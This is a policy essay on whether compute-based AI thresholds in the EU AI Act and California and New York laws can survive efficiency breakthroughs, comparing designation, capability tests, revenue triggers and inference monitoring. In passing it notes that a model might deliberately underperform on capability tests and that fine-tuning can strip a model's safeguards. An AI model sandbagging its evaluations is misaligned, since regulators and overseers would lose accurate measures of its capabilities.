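Some outsiders get more access to new models than others. Before launching GPT-5.6 in June, OpenAI showed the US government what the models could do and, at the government's request, first released them to a small group of trusted partners, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). METR (2026) also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without safeguards, and could read its raw reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR does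 not list training compute or training methods among the information it received, and an analyst would need these to recognise an efficiency breakthrough.

Secrecy can use up the lead time of a scaling test, and it makes the catch-up delay look shorter than it is. If the best internal model is six months ahead of the best public one, an outsider learns of a new method's success six months late, which could be the test's whole lead time. A follower seven months behind the best public model is then 13 months behind the best internal one. If the leader becomes slower to release its models, an analyst might wrongly conclude that others are catching up faster.

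Secrecy also distorts which claims reach the public. A start-up that needs investors has reason to announce a gain in efficiency early and present it favourably, while a leading company may prefer to keep the same discovery from its competitors. Public claims therefore come disproportionately from the companies with the most reason to exaggerate.

Physical evidence such as chip purchases and power use probably would not reveal a more efficient method, because a leading company that found one would likely keep buying chips.

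The summaries of internal risks that California requires have a similar gap, because they cover only models above the state's compute threshold. If a company secretly trained an equally capable model with 10^24 FLOP, it would not have to mention that model in the summaries.

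## Rules designed to survive a technical shift

Outsiders may learn of an efficiency breakthrough only after a company has used it. A compute-based rule then protects people only if officials can change it quickly or regulate a dangerous model on some other basis.

### European powers to amend and designate

The EU AI Act gives officials more room to adapt than the American state laws do. The European Commission's official text of *Article 51* says the Commission "shall" amend the threshold of 10^25 FLOP when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", for example because algorithms have improved. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty. The Commission would amend the threshold through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers granted by an existing law. Under *Article 97* of the Act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then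 have three months to object, and either can extend this to six.

With this power, the rule no longer depends on change being slow enough for ordinary legislation. It still depends on capability tracking training compute, and it now also depends on officials knowing when the figure is wrong and which way to move it. The term "state of the art" does not settle the direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but Heim and Koessler read the Act as aimed at whichever models are at the frontier at the time, which would mean raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow.

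On 27 July 2026, two years after the Act's publication, its threshold was still 10^25 FLOP. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP in July 2024 would have needed about 1.1 × 10^24 by then if efficiency had improved threefold a year, or 10^23 if it had improved tenfold a year.

The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold as a systemic risk without changing the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets it do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. Under *Article 90*, the panel can send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for classification. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Once they send an alert, the EU's AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, as Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation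 of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports.

Designation does not assume that dangerous models are above the compute threshold, but it works only if somebody finds the model. The criteria may not help much when the developer is obscure. They include a model's capabilities, size, training data and compute, but also its number of users. The Act presumes a high market impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and a small company with an unusually efficient model might have hardly any.

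Designation also raises a legal difficulty, because a model must have capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler find the meaning of "equivalent" somewhat unclear. If that standard rises as the most advanced models improve, a model trained with little compute that matched last year's best might not qualify, even if last year's best was dangerous. A breakthrough could easily let a small developer build such a model.

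There appears to be no official record of the European Commission designating a model below the threshold. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover and have the model withdrawn, but it prefers to start with technical discussions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, which suggests that the AI Office is also questioning companies whose models are below the threshold. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent safety incidents.

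### Review clauses in American state laws

The yearly reviews in California and New York keep all the assumptions behind the 10^26 FLOP figure. They allow the figure to be checked regularly, but rely on legislators to act on the resulting recommendations. Both laws are too new for legislators to have done so.

The rules could lag a breakthrough by about two and a half years. If the breakthrough came just after one review, the next might be almost a year away, and a new law at New York's pace would take another eighteen months. Even without the breakthrough, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall 16-fold in that time if efficiency tripled each year, and more than 300-fold if it rose tenfold each year.

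### Triggers based on tested capability

Article 51 of the EU AI Act already contains a trigger that doesn't depend on a FLOP count. It covers any general-purpose model found to have high-impact capabilities through "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. In principle, this trigger would still work if a technical shift made training compute irrelevant.

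Someone has to run the right tests, but a small developer below the threshold has little reason to look for dangerous abilities in its own model. Even a thorough tester can miss them. Heim and Koessler point out that it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability and that small changes to a question can alter the result. Companies can also choose favourable tests, and a model might deliberately underperform.

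Companies also partly decide what a test result means. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that providers' own criteria still influence what counts as "frontier", and that providers do not have to disclose how they decide that an evaluation is conclusive or that testing can stop. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such decisions visible without dictating them. An open letter that Uuk summarises asks the EU to build its own capacity to check providers' claims, including those about compute.

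Official standards may take years. *AI Act*, a European Parliament research briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the European Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. For high-risk AI systems, which the law treats as a separate category, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026.

A threshold based on effective compute would be a compromise between counting operations and testing ability. But regulators would have to choose a baseline and a performance measure, and they could calculate the total only after training. Publishing the total could also reveal how far a company's algorithms had advanced. Heim and Koessler recommend effective compute for companies' internal use, such as deciding when to run safety tests, but not for regulation at present.

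### Triggers based on the developer

A rule could instead apply to companies above a certain size or level of spending, regardless of what they train or how. California and New York use revenue only to select which developers above the compute threshold have extra duties. A rule based on revenue alone would still cover a leading company that switched to a completely different design. The EU similarly regulates online platforms by size, requiring services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks.

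Such a rule assumes that dangerous models come from big organisations, rather than that they need a lot of compute. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million, and Magic spent about $4 million on its larger run, so a threshold based on the cost of a single run would have to be very low to catch either. A company's total research spending is harder to shrink, because it includes failed experiments and staff as well as the final run. A threshold based on total spending would still miss a start-up that copied a published method, and a large company might move risky work into a small subsidiary unless the rule counted related companies together.

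The number of users is worse for this purpose, because a model can be dangerous in the hands of a few people.

### Oversight of inference

Oversight can also apply to how a model is used. This approach doesn't assume that training compute determines what a model can do, so it deals directly with inference scaling. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI and found that the technology needed for 15 of them was already in commercial use. For example, cloud companies could identify their customers and keep records, much as banks do. The ratings cover whether the technology is available, not whether it would withstand an opponent. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five.

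The new assumption is that dangerous use goes through a company that cooperates. Ansari found no method adequate against a state-level operator that runs the model itself. Someone with a copy of a model's parameters can remove its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, although outside controls, such as a cloud company's, may remain. Checking individual requests also intrudes more on privacy than checking a training run.

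How well monitoring by cloud companies works depends on the type of shift. A model like o1 that needs a lot of compute for its best answers would probably run in a data centre, where a cloud company could monitor it. The system that Byrnes predicts would run on one gaming graphics card, so nobody would need to rent cloud compute to use it.

### The dispute over keeping compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in a 2024 paper that fixed compute thresholds mislead regulators. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a 2024 Cohere policy primer based on her paper, makes two main objections. The first is that better data, refinements after pre-training and new designs improve models without a matching rise in compute. The second is that a model's risk depends on its data, safety training and use as well as its capability. Fixed thresholds could therefore encourage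 developers to game the compute count, and could draw attention away from harm that smaller models are already causing.

Some of Cohere's evidence is weaker than it looks. The primer lists small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B. But 8B and 180B are parameter counts, and a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on more text. Cohere also says that Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in 2012, and that other researchers needed only two cores and four graphics chips a year later. Much of that change came from better hardware, which reduces the number of chips but not necessarily the number of operations.

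The objection that no existing model was likely to reach the thresholds is also out of date. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used five times as much compute as the American threshold.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of a threshold, which they propose only as a first filter before testing. They think most AI rules should not depend on compute. Estimates of risk would be a more direct measure, but they take too much work to serve as the filter. Heim and Koessler compare their approach to American environmental rules, under which officials study a contaminant's risk in detail only if its concentration exceeds a set level.

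Cohere argues in its primer that thresholds work in medicine and aviation because the measured quantity has a clear relationship to harm, as low birth weight does. If that relationship is poor, a threshold used as a first filter makes errors that later tests cannot correct, because nobody tests the models it lets through. Cohere expects more and more models well below the compute threshold to outperform models above it.

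Events since 2024 support parts of both arguments. Heim and Koessler expected that refinements after pre-training would not let a model catch up with others trained on orders of magnitude more compute. They were nearly right about the size of the gain, since Epoch AI's central estimate is that reasoning training was worth roughly a tenfold increase in training compute. But that was enough to change the ranking of models, and GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute. I think there is still a good case for using compute to find the most advanced models early, but a poor one for treating every model below the threshold as safe, which neither side recommends. Heim and Koessler would add other measures as compute becomes a worse guide.

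Both sides also accept that thresholds need to change over time, and Cohere recommends "dynamic" ones. But a poorly designed dynamic threshold could easily make matters worse. Heim and Koessler describe one design that sets the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. With the largest runs of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, that threshold would now be 1.3 × 10^26, or 13 times the European figure. It would have risen while the compute needed for a given capability fell.

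A threshold could instead fall automatically at the expected rate of efficiency gains. It would keep up with steady progress if regulators chose the right rate, but published estimates range from about threefold to 60-fold a year. Heim and Koessler also suggest a safety margin of about tenfold for future refinements. Ordinary progress would gradually use up that margin, and a 30-fold breakthrough would exceed it at once.

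### Preparing for a shift nobody predicted

Langan Riekhof and Lin accept that governments cannot eliminate surprise, so they also propose ways to respond to it better. One is to give policymakers a permanent devil's advocate, who would make them take unlikely events seriously and prepare for them. For compute thresholds, the advocate might regularly argue that the next dangerous model will need less than 10^24 FLOP and ask what the regulator would do about it.

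Intelligence agencies in the United States and Israel have had similar units for decades. Israeli officials still dismissed the plan for Hamas's 2023 attack as "imaginary", so having such a unit is not enough. Langan Riekhof and Lin would put their unit closer to decision-makers, which might help with leaders who, according to Betts, often reject correct estimates. The unit could also become a formality.

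A second proposal is to write and rehearse response plans for particular fields. Langan Riekhof and Lin give the example of quantum computers that can break encryption, where agencies could decide now what to do when old secrets become readable. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 suggest that such preparation helps, since replacement standards already existed. Regulators have no comparable substitute for a compute threshold, but they could at least draft an emergency amendment and arrange in advance for a laboratory to test new training methods at several scales.

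Langan Riekhof and Lin also want reviewers to ask after a surprise why leaders ignored warnings, why they had no plan and what harm their inaction did. They argue that studying only failures of warning lets policymakers avoid blame. Such a review would be fairer if it also counted the warnings that leaders were right to ignore, because otherwise every dismissal would look careless in hindsight.

In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposed legislation would also put outside evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, had said of an earlier version in September that much of what Amodei wanted was already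 law in Europe.

The wait would provide extra time if a breakthrough inside a leading company produced a much stronger model, regardless of the amount of compute used. It would not start if a smaller company used the same breakthrough to match last year's best model cheaply. The evaluators might be more useful for early warning, provided they could see training methods and compute records.

The other measure comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work without standards to check against. The accord applies to named companies, so a paradigm shift at one of them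 would not end its commitments, but the accord does not cover DeepSeek or Magic.

### Response time and lead time

No defined warning indicator automatically triggers any of these measures. The state reviews and the accord follow a set schedule. The Commission amends the threshold "when necessary", and Amodei's wait begins with a stronger model, not with evidence that training has become cheaper. Langan Riekhof and Lin do not specify what would trigger a response plan. The scientific panel's alert comes closest, but it concerns a model that someone has already noticed, and the AI Office may decide not to act on it.

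The table compares how long each response takes with the rough lead times of three indicators: a low-compute model that matches the frontier (0 to 7 months), a scaling test in which a new method's gain persists (3 to 12 months), and a sudden stop in publication (6 to 24 months).

| Response | Time needed | Low-compute model | Scaling test | Stop in publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU designates one model | Two weeks to consider an alert, plus the decision | Often in time | In time | In time |
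| EU amends the threshold | Usually 3 to 6 months, plus drafting | Rarely in time | Sometimes | Usually |
| EU amends the AI Act | About 8 months in 2025–26 | Too late | Sometimes | Usually |
| A state passes a new law | About 18 months in New York | Too late | Too late | Sometimes |
| A state waits for its yearly review first | Up to 30 months | Too late | Too late | Too late |

Amending the Act took eight months, from the Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*) to the amended text of July 2026. This may be unusually quick. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes were more cosmetic than real and mainly gave the EU more time. The original Act took about three years from proposal to publication, and the Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until two years after that.

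Officials would also need time to confirm a warning. Some tests of the Tiny Recursive Model took ten months. If the Commission waited that long and then needed six months to amend the threshold, the whole process would take sixteen months, longer than the lead time of a scaling test. The Commission could designate a suspicious model sooner on weaker evidence, but a mistake would be a fairly heavy burden on the provider, which must wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

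A regulator can allow for slow procedures by setting the threshold lower from the start. Suppose a dangerous capability needs C FLOP today, a change to the rule takes d years, and the new figure must then last r years until the next change. To keep covering the capability, the threshold must be no higher than:

C / g^(d + r)

For a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP and a rule that must last one year, the results are:

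| Procedure | Threshold if g = 3 | Threshold if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| EU amendment (d = 0.5) | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| New state law (d = 1.5) | 6.4 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^23 |

So at threefold yearly gains, the slower procedure needs a threshold a third as high to give the same protection, which means more paperwork for developers of harmless models. Protecting against an unannounced 30-fold breakthrough would mean dividing each threshold by another 30. Even the highest would then be about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of what DeepSeek used for V3.
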